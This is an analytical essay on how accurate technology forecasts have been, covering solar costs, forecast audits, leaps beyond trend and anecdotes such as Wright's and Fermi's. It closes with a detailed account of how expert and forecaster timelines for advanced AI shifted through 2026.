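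A flat forecast quickly becomes far too low when the quantity grows exponentially. Way and colleagues put solar energy's growth at 44% a year over three decades. If installations grow at that rate, a flat forecast is too low by a factor of six after five years.

The agency's defence that its scenarios are not predictions does not cover its shorter-term market forecasts, which it presents as forecasts. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that the agency's May 2021 forecast of new renewable capacity for that year was nearly 40% higher than its forecast a year earlier, which had assumed that the pandemic would do serious damage. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, calculated that by December 2022 the agency expected 76% more renewable growth over its forecast period than it had two years before. The agency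 attributed the latest increase to new government policies, which is a reasonable explanation for a single revision.

It is a weaker excuse for two decades of misses. Outsiders could predict the direction of the agency's next revision, which is better evidence of a flaw in its method than any single miss.

The agency does forecast some things well. Lopez and colleagues (2025) compared every outlook from 1993 to 2022 with what happened, in an audit that Pielke discusses in *Hits and Misses*. pv magazine reports that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for renewable power, and for solar above all, were far too low. Total energy demand changes slowly, so a method that assumes modest change works well for it. The agency has since changed its view of solar. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) reports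 that the agency's 2024 outlook projects solar will become the world's largest source of electricity by 2033.

Extrapolating solar's exponential growth would have failed too. Farmer and Lafond noted that a simple extrapolation had solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027, whereas an agency's optimistic scenario had panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only a fraction of all energy, so the extrapolation will miss by a wide margin. They gave no error estimate for it and warned that production strays from an exponential more than cost does. Sales growth eventually tapers off as the market fills, producing an S-shaped curve, but *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) finds that the standard ways of fitting such curves are also biased.

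### Does the contrast with fusion and cars hold up?

Experts mostly underestimated how fast solar, wind and battery costs would fall, but overestimated how quickly fusion power and self-driving cars would develop. The cost curves also had error bars that researchers had checked on dozens of other technologies, while the fusion and self-driving forecasts had no comparable error bars. Sevilla and Riedel's quantum forecast gave a range, but it was supported by only a short test.

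Nuclear fission has been on sale since the 1950s, so it belongs with solar panels, but its costs rose. Farmer and Lafond say that costs increased by a factor of two or three in the United States and have tended to rise worldwide. South Korea, which built similar reactors repeatedly, is usually cited as the exception. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three, so experts were too optimistic about a technology that had already passed its threshold.

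This suggests that part of the contrast depends on who was forecasting. Many of the solar projections came from modellers and agencies with nothing to sell, whereas many of the predicted dates for fusion and self-driving cars came from people who needed funding for the work. Reactor cost forecasts may fit that pattern, since utilities and manufacturers had reason to quote low figures. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing promoters' and outsiders' forecasts for the same technology.

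The datasets also consist mostly of technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if it had at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures and its unit of output had stayed the same. A technology that never reached the market has no such figures. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar, because their costs showed no statistically significant fall over the whole period. A forecaster at the start of each series could not have known which ones to drop.

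Way and colleagues say that even among technologies in use, the vast majority have had roughly constant costs after inflation. Carbon capture has been used commercially in oil production for 50 years without becoming cheaper. The tested error bars therefore apply to technologies already known to be improving. It is doubtful whether fusion would join them by following a solar-style cost curve from the first plant onwards, since fission, its nearest relative, became more expensive.

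The selection matters less once a technology has a long record of its own. After ten years of rising reactor costs, a random walk with drift would have forecast further rises. But trends can change. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of reaching orbit has followed Wright's law closely, with a steeper slope since about 2010. A forecaster who used only the earlier data would have been too pessimistic. The trend in fusion changed for the worse when the tokamak triple product stalled after 26 years of regular growth.

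A short record leaves a modeller even more choices, such as whether experience carries over from one country's factories to another's, or from one design to another. *The structure of technological learning* shows for electrolysers that reasonable choices give materially different forecasts, even with the same percentage fall in cost per doubling. Fission forecasts presumably have this problem too, if each country's engineers had to learn mostly from their own few reactors.

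Forecasters also can't use a cost curve to predict when a new capability will appear, because the curve requires a product whose price people can already record. The price of a transistor fell by about 40% a year for decades. Forecasters could use that trend to estimate what a billion transistors would cost, but not what engineers would be able to do with them. Fusion electricity has no price to extrapolate, and driverless taxi rides had none in 2015.

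### How a smooth curve produces a sudden event

A smooth fall in cost can still cause an abrupt change in what people buy. Suppose a rival power source has a constant price and solar power gets 10% cheaper every year. Solar power can be more expensive for decades and then go from 10% above the rival's price to about 10% below it in two years. Buyers who care only about price will switch during those two years.

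The date when one technology becomes cheaper than another is easier to forecast than the date of a fusion plant, because both prices are public. Farmer and Lafond work through a case in which solar's rival starts at a third of the solar price in 2013 and on average gets no cheaper. If the solar price falls by about 10% a year, it will take ln(3)/0.10, or about 11 years, to fall to a third of its 2013 level, so the two prices should cross in 2024.

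Uncertainty about a technology's future price also makes it uncertain when the technology will become cheaper than a rival. If solar starts at three times the price of a rival whose price stays constant, the formula gives it about a 10% chance of being cheaper after five years, 50% after 11 and 78% after 20. The typical error in the log price at 11 years is 0.77, which equals nearly eight years of progress at 10% a year. Transistors improve so much faster that they would close the same gap in about two years, with a typical error of about one year. Forecasters can therefore date a crossing well only if the technology improves quickly relative to the random variation in its price, and solar power is a rather poor case because its price falls more slowly.

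Buyers don't all switch at once, because sunshine, wages, interest rates and the price of the alternative differ from place to place. Way and colleagues find that solar power in the most expensive places takes just under a decade to fall to what it cost in the cheapest places at the start. A switch that takes two years in one market could therefore take about ten years worldwide.

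## Audits of forecasts across many technologies

People write about fusion, self-driving cars and quantum computers partly because they have taken so long, so forecasts about them may be worse than most. Several researchers have checked much larger collections of old forecasts, on subjects from satellites to tank guns. They found hit rates from 14% to 76%, but much of that variation comes from differences in what they counted as a hit.

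### Did it happen by the date?

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". About 45 of the 100 received an average rating of at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true. The highest-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the lowest-rated were long human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

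Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected to do far better. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, notes that they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They also gave odds of up to five to one in favour (83%) to a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, so they presumably thought everything on the main list had a higher chance. A forecaster who gave all 100 a 90% chance and saw 45 come true would have an average squared error of 0.45. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

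Military forecasters seem to have done well. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each statement from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) repeat the figure as a reason for NATO to use such forecasts when planning research.

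The scoring was generous, though. A technology counted if any country had a finished system that passed its tests, or if it was on sale or in experimental use. A prediction was not penalized if the technology arrived 15 years early. The scientists also had to guess what many brief, vague statements had meant. The study did not count technologies that appeared by 2020 but that nobody on the list had foreseen, an omission that Kott and Perconti call profound.

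### Did it happen on time?

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, applied a stricter rule to 300 technology forecasts. The event had to occur, and the predicted year could be off by at most 30% of the forecast's length, or three years for a ten-year forecast. Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, compared with 14% of longer ones.

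Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, then commissioned a second audit from Mullins, one of the same researchers. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the 30% rule to forecasts about technology, population, energy and the economy made at least ten years ahead. Of 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, Mullins could check 435, and 35% of those passed. Among the technology forecasts, 37% passed.

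The hit rate hardly changed with how far ahead the forecasts looked. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But long forecasts are easier to get right by luck, because the rule allows a 30-year forecast to be off by up to nine years in either direction. In Mullins's model of random guessing, a ten-year forecast counts as correct 12% of the time and a 30-year forecast 32% of the time. By that measure, the ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing, while the longest ones did only slightly better than guessing.

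The methods differed more:

| Method | Forecasts that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend in the numbers | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Extending a trend by judgement | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 10 of 61 | 16% |

The table compares a few documents as much as it compares methods. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 come from a single report, which the RAND Corporation published in 1964, and all 37 forecasts in the second row come from one NASA report. The table therefore doesn't prove that experts are bad at forecasting. Some of the RAND forecasts are also very hard to score. One predicted a light, rocket-type weapon for soldiers by 1984. The bazooka had existed since 1942, so the checkers marked the forecast as 42 years off, though they suspected that they had misunderstood it.

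Mullins also concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess, but the test doesn't support this. The test checked only whether each method was clearly worse than guessing, so a method could pass without being any better. The expert forecasts scored below the guess rate, which was 21% averaged over all horizons.

Fye and colleagues had found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In Mullins's sample, experts did worst at both. With the most extreme errors removed, Mullins recorded an arrival date for 19 of 58 expert forecasts, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts that extended a numerical trend.

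Both audits also found that predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early. This does not necessarily contradict the records of fusion and self-driving cars, because a forecast's error can be measured only if the event has happened. Mullins could calculate an error for 236 of the roughly 420 forecasts in the analysis. Most of the others predicted events that had still not happened, which makes them the most similar to forecasts of fusion power.

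### What the audits can support

Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, had commissioned Mullins's audit to learn how far ahead people can forecast. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concludes that neither that audit nor the others taught him much. Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. "General immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, for example, could mean one universal vaccine or several common ones. Others are precise, but nobody kept the figures needed to check them. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so a 50% hit rate could reflect either good judgement or overconfidence.

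His most damaging objection is that nobody knows how hard the questions were. Anyone can get a high score by predicting that the world's population will grow. A fair comparison would need a simple rival forecast of the same events, such as a poll or a straight line through earlier data, and the old studies seldom have one. He doesn't find the random-guess models in the two timing audits a convincing substitute. Forecasters also had little reason to be accurate if they did not expect anyone to check. No study assigned methods at random, so a good result might be due to the method, the subject or the forecasters.

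I think he is right about the overall hit rates, which are close to meaningless unless we know how the forecasts were scored. But forecasts about computing and related fields did better than others in three audits that used different scoring rules, samples and judges. In Albright's audit, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, against fewer than half in the other fields. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for sensing, computing and communication, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest.

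Albright's explanation is that computing already had steady trends in cost and performance by 1967, which forecasters could extend. This fits the hindcasts on chips and solar panels. It may be incomplete, because some of the computing forecasts were also fairly safe. Large companies already used computers by 1967, so predicting their pervasive use by 2000 was less risky than predicting hibernation.

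### How often progress leaps ahead of its trend

Forecasts that extend a trend fail when the technology suddenly leaps ahead. The research group AI Impacts tried to find out how often this happens. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) calls such a leap a discontinuity and measures it by how many years ahead of the trend it is. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

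The group examined 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Twelve had one that equaled at least a century of progress and clearly departed from the earlier trend. Only ten events, including the first atomic bombs, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the Pyramid of Djoser, produced all of these large, clear discontinuities. Their average rate was about 0.1% per trend per year, or a 3% chance over 30 years.

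Even 3% is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because the group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain leaps. The size of a leap can also depend heavily on the curve drawn through the earlier points. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had been speeding up, as the Royal Navy's figures suggest. The choice of metric can matter too. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead in energy per kilogram but not clearly ahead in energy per dollar. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* complains that people choose the metric and the period to suit their story, which is a risk whether the story is of sudden or gradual change.

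Some of the leaps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aircraft became faster year by year after 1903, but could not break the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, they flew about four times as fast as the best liner. If the Wright brothers' first aircraft had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds.

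Long-range missiles are a similar case. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace thinks that someone who had watched rockets improve could have predicted this leap. High-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, would have been much harder to predict. Physicists took the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, but in 1987 researchers found a material that superconducted at more than 90.

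These figures measure how machines and materials improved, not what people expected. A leap in performance can be a surprise or can happen when forecast, so the frequency of such leaps does not show how often forecasts fail.

### What Wright, Rutherford and Fermi said

The best-known evidence that experts fail to see a technology coming is a handful of stories. In one of them, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in December 1903. Wilbur recalled the remark seven years after making it, in a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France. Other accounts have him saying "not within our lifetime" or not for a thousand years.

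Wilbur had reason to be gloomy, because the brothers' 1901 glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel and found that the published figures they had relied on were misleading. Their 1902 glider flew well, and by that December they were writing to manufacturers about an engine. Wilbur's forecast had therefore changed completely about a year before the flight, but few outsiders knew. In October 1903, ten weeks before the flight, a New York Times editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years.

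Ernest Rutherford's "moonshine" remark of September 1933 is better documented, since The Times reported the speech the next day. Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired particles at atoms and used far more energy than they released. He was right about that method but wrong to dismiss the whole idea of power from atoms, though he gave no date. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford was less dismissive in private, and that he advised a senior British defence official to keep an eye on the subject.

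The physicist Leo Szilard later recalled an exchange from early 1939, weeks after news of nuclear fission reached America. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant. Fermi said 10%, and Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Fermi then helped with the experiments that made a chain reaction look more likely, and ran the first reactor in December 1942. A single 10% forecast for something that later happens is not much of a mistake, since events given that chance should happen one time in ten.

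Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the Wright and Fermi stories in the 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky describes a fire alarm as a signal that makes it socially acceptable to act, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and argues that no such signal will come before artificial general intelligence. Important inventions have often seemed decades away just five years before they appeared, even to the people who were about to make them, and outsiders knew even less. An expert's estimate of fifty years is therefore poor evidence that there is plenty of time.

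One objection is that people remember these stories because of how they ended, and don't tell stories about the engineers who correctly said in 1901 that some other machine was fifty years away. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this, and grants that people were also saying "fifty years" long before the inventions were near. The stories show that a technology can arrive early despite a leading expert's pessimistic forecast, but not how often such forecasts are wrong. If experts said "fifty years" about 100 technologies and three arrived within five years, every anecdote would come from those three, and the experts would still have been right to expect a longer wait for the other 97.

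### The cases that make no story

Whether a sudden change in forecasts is a useful sign depends on four kinds of case, and all four exist:

| | The technology arrived | It has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecasts jumped** | Nuclear chain reaction (1942) | Cold fusion |
| **Forecasts did not jump** | Powered flight (1903), as outsiders saw it; satellite broadcasts to homes | Long human hibernation; cheap and effective missile defence |

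The chain reaction belongs in the first cell because opinion changed within months. Fermi gave his 10% estimate in early 1939. That August, Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard had helped to write, called a chain reaction in the immediate future "almost certain". The two estimates came from different people, and Szilard had always been more hopeful, but in the months between, experiments had shown that fission releases the neutrons a chain reaction needs.

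In March 1989 two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced cold fusion, or fusion at room temperature, in a jar. The state soon voted $5 million for research. Other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the result, and by November a US government panel had found no convincing evidence for it.

The bottom row includes both good and bad forecasts. Kahn and Wiener appear to have been about equally confident that home satellite broadcasts and long human hibernation would arrive by 2000, but only the broadcasts did. *Welcome to the Future* quotes the writer Arthur C. Clarke's list of inventions that people had long expected, which includes flying machines and telephones but also levitation, teleportation and immortality. Clarke contrasted these with discoveries such as X-rays, which nobody had predicted.

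To judge whether a jump means that a technology is close, a researcher would need to know how often the technology arrives after a jump and how often it arrives in a similar period without one. Nobody seems to have counted. The audits don't provide these rates, because they consist almost entirely of forecasts that something would happen. Mullins's data include no forecasts that an event would not happen before some date, such as Wright's. The anecdotes are mostly forecasts that something would not happen, so they are skewed the other way. A count made now would also overstate how many technologies never arrive, because some of those that haven't arrived are only late.

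Fusion, self-driving cars and quantum computers add three cases at most. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much a few cases can show. Suppose that some unknown share of threshold technologies arrive later than their early forecasts, and that at first every share from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. If s out of n cases turn out late, the chance that the next one will be late is

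(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Only fusion and self-driving cars can be scored so far, and both were late. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives an estimate of 75% for the share of threshold technologies that arrive late, with a 95% chance that the true share is between 29% and 99%. If quantum computing were late too, the estimate would be 80% and the range 40% to 99%. To be 95% sure that at least nine in ten threshold technologies arrive late, a researcher would need 28 late ones in a row.

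There is even less evidence about jumps. In the clearest case, optimism about self-driving cars surged around 2016, but the cars did not arrive by the promised dates. Based on that one failure, the estimated chance that the next surge will be right is 1/3, with a range from 1% to 84%.

Laplace's rule also assumes that nobody chose the cases for their outcomes. If people discuss fusion and self-driving cars because they were late, finding that they were late adds no information, and the estimate stays at 50%. Kahn and Wiener's list avoids this problem because they wrote it 33 years before anyone could know the results. But nobody seems to have tracked how forecasts for its 100 items changed during those years.

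## How forecasts of advanced AI have moved

Several groups have repeatedly published forecasts of advanced AI, so the changes in their dates are unusually well documented. Most of the dates are far earlier now than they were in 2020, but some forecasters pushed theirs back in 2025 before bringing them forward in 2026, most abruptly in November.

### Ninety-five predictions since 1950

For the first sixty years, forecasts of advanced AI looked much like those of fusion. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, the earliest from 1950. The most common prediction, made by over a third of the predictors, was that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

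At least one early forecast was bolder. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference predicted that about ten scientists would make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examine this case in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the mistake to a spreadsheet error and notes that the public dataset did not separate experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agree that it was a mistake, so their paper is not evidence that expertise is useless for forecasting AI.

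People who volunteer a date in public may also be unusually optimistic. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. They were right, and they outnumbered the known public predictions from before 1980 by about ten to one.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the 2024 answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

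One of those answers was still much too late. In December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI's agents solved one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast. None of the dated forecasts for self-driving cars has missed by that much so far.

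The three earlier waves give median dates for two much broader events:

| Survey | Machines beat humans at every task | Years remaining | Machines can do every job | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

The "every task" date was stable from 2016 to 2022, while the "every job" date moved later by 28 years. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, little more than a year apart, the two dates moved earlier by 13 and 48 years respectively. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that interval. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, against 738 the year before, and invited authors from more conferences, so some of the change may come from who answered. But *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the dates for most of the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys also moved earlier.

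The gap between the two columns is hard to defend. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to economic deployment, but respondents were told in both questions to consider only whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. A 69-year difference between two descriptions of nearly the same event suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind. The 13-year jump is much smaller than this wording effect, but it is still evidence of a change in opinion because the wording was the same in both years.

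The medians also depend on analysts' choices. Each respondent gave only three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

### A forecasting site and an expert panel

In the year to February 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI slipped two years, to 2033. By July it was November 2030, earlier than before the slip.

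The site also has a question about "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass a short list of tests. The Decoder once reported a forecast of January 2026 for this, about 25 years earlier than the forecast from early 2020. That month passed and the question was still open. The median forecast was June 2028 in one later Metaculus reading, and in July 2026 it was September 2027. The tests include the old video game Montezuma's Revenge, so the date could slip just because no laboratory bothers to run them.

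The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is far more cautious. The panel counts AI as general when it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median date if that happens is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on other subjects.

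The 2050 date assumes that advanced AI arrives this century, which leaves out a 20% chance that it doesn't. On that assumption, the experts put the chance of arrival at 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. With the 20% included, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is in about 2057 if the conditional chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065.

This was the first time the panel had answered the question about general AI, so there is no earlier forecast to compare with its date. But the institute repeated a question from mid-2025 about how important AI will be in 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as farming. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose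 from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The target year was the same both times, so the answers are directly comparable, and they were fairly stable over those nine months. The panel has not answered either question since AI solved Navier–Stokes.

### The AI Futures Project changes its mind three times

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superhuman during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues added a note that November explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. His co-author Eli Lifland told the podcast AXRP that Kokotajlo's median had been close to the scenario's dates when the group began writing (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026).

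Lifland's own median forecast for the arrival of general AI was 2031 when the scenario came out. It moved to 2033 in July 2025, after the group corrected mistakes in its model and a study found that AI tools had slowed some programmers. By November it was 2035. His median moved four years later over ten months of 2025 and early 2026.

The forecasts then moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The group defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed.

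Less than three months later, the forecasts changed a great deal. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

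The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of this by the end of 2028, and the others had expected it later. The group also puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo's figure for the end of 2027 was 23%, down from 25%, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

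A jump of this size can be rational. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement as the sum of squared changes in a forecast. By that measure, a forecaster at 23% should expect total movement of 0.23 × 0.77, or 0.18, before the question is settled, and a rise to 50% accounts for only 0.07 of that. Whether this particular jump was justified depends heavily on METR's estimate, and METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If the true speed-up were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2, which would be much less surprising.

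Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extrapolating the recent pace of progress gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated suggested late 2027, and employees' reports of how much AI helped them suggested mid-2028. The group's main model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. These methods share some evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The group published quickly, warned that there might be errors, and could not determine why its August model had been so wrong.

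### Other revisions in November 2026

Other forecasters also shortened their timelines that month. Sentinel, a forecasting group, brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Earlier in the year, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason.

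Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Erdil has argued publicly for a wait of several decades. The 2040 median implies a wait of only fourteen years, so Erdil's forecast may have moved closer too, although the two statements may not refer to the same event.

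### Dates that approach faster than time passes

In many of these series, the years remaining fell by much more than one a year:

| Series | Period | Predicted date | Slope of years remaining | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, every task | 2016–2022 | 2061 to 2060 | −1.2 | Stable |
| AI researchers, every task | 2022–2023 | 2060 to 2047 | −14 | Jump earlier |
| Metaculus, general AI | 2020–2025 | 2070 to 2031 | −9 | Earlier, too few readings to classify |
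| Metaculus, general AI | February 2025–February 2026 | 2031 to 2033 | +1 | Moderate move later |
| Metaculus, general AI | February–July 2026 | 2033 to late 2030 | about −6 | Jump earlier |
| Lifland, general AI | April 2025–January 2026 | 2031 to 2035 | about +4 | Jump later |
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | January–April 2026 | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | about −6 | Jump earlier |
| Kokotajlo, superhuman AI researcher | August–November 2026 | End of 2028 to 2027 | −5 or steeper | Jump earlier |

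The slopes over a few months look extreme because they turn a change of a year or two into an annual rate. Their sign is more informative than their size. In the simple waiting models, the slope never falls below −1 for a forecaster who learns only that the technology hasn't arrived, because the hazard rate can't be negative. The forecast date moves earlier only if the forecaster gets some other news or changes their mind about old evidence. None of the main fusion series moved earlier like this. The closest match is the small rise in the quantum computing panel's odds for 2035 after Google's Willow chip.

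### Forecasts that have come due

Some shorter forecasts can already be scored, and most of those about what AI would be able to do were too cautious.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the clearest case, because people gave probabilities years ahead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal by the end of 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold standard in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42. The superforecasters' squared-error score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both very poor. Paul Christiano, who had been too optimistic about self-driving cars, was too pessimistic here and gave the event less than 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%, closer but still low.

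| Forecast | Forecaster | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | Benjamin Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | Median expert on the panel | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Median expert on the panel | 3.4 hours of human work | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
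| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Pace of progress on the measures in *AI 2027* | Its authors | 100% | About 75% by July 2026 |

The panel's median expert had not expected AI to score even 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro until the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached that score on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. Todd, a panel member, had been more optimistic than most of the panel about both tests.

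He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) judges them more harshly. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the olympiad medal came true. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by then. The site picks the loudest predictions, so its 20% hit rate is weak evidence about leaders' forecasts in general. It also counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, whereas Todd's rule gives it some credit.

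*AI 2027* was also too optimistic, at least on its numerical measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first put progress at 65% of the predicted pace, then revised this to about 75% when more data came in. The scenario was too cautious about revenue, however. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

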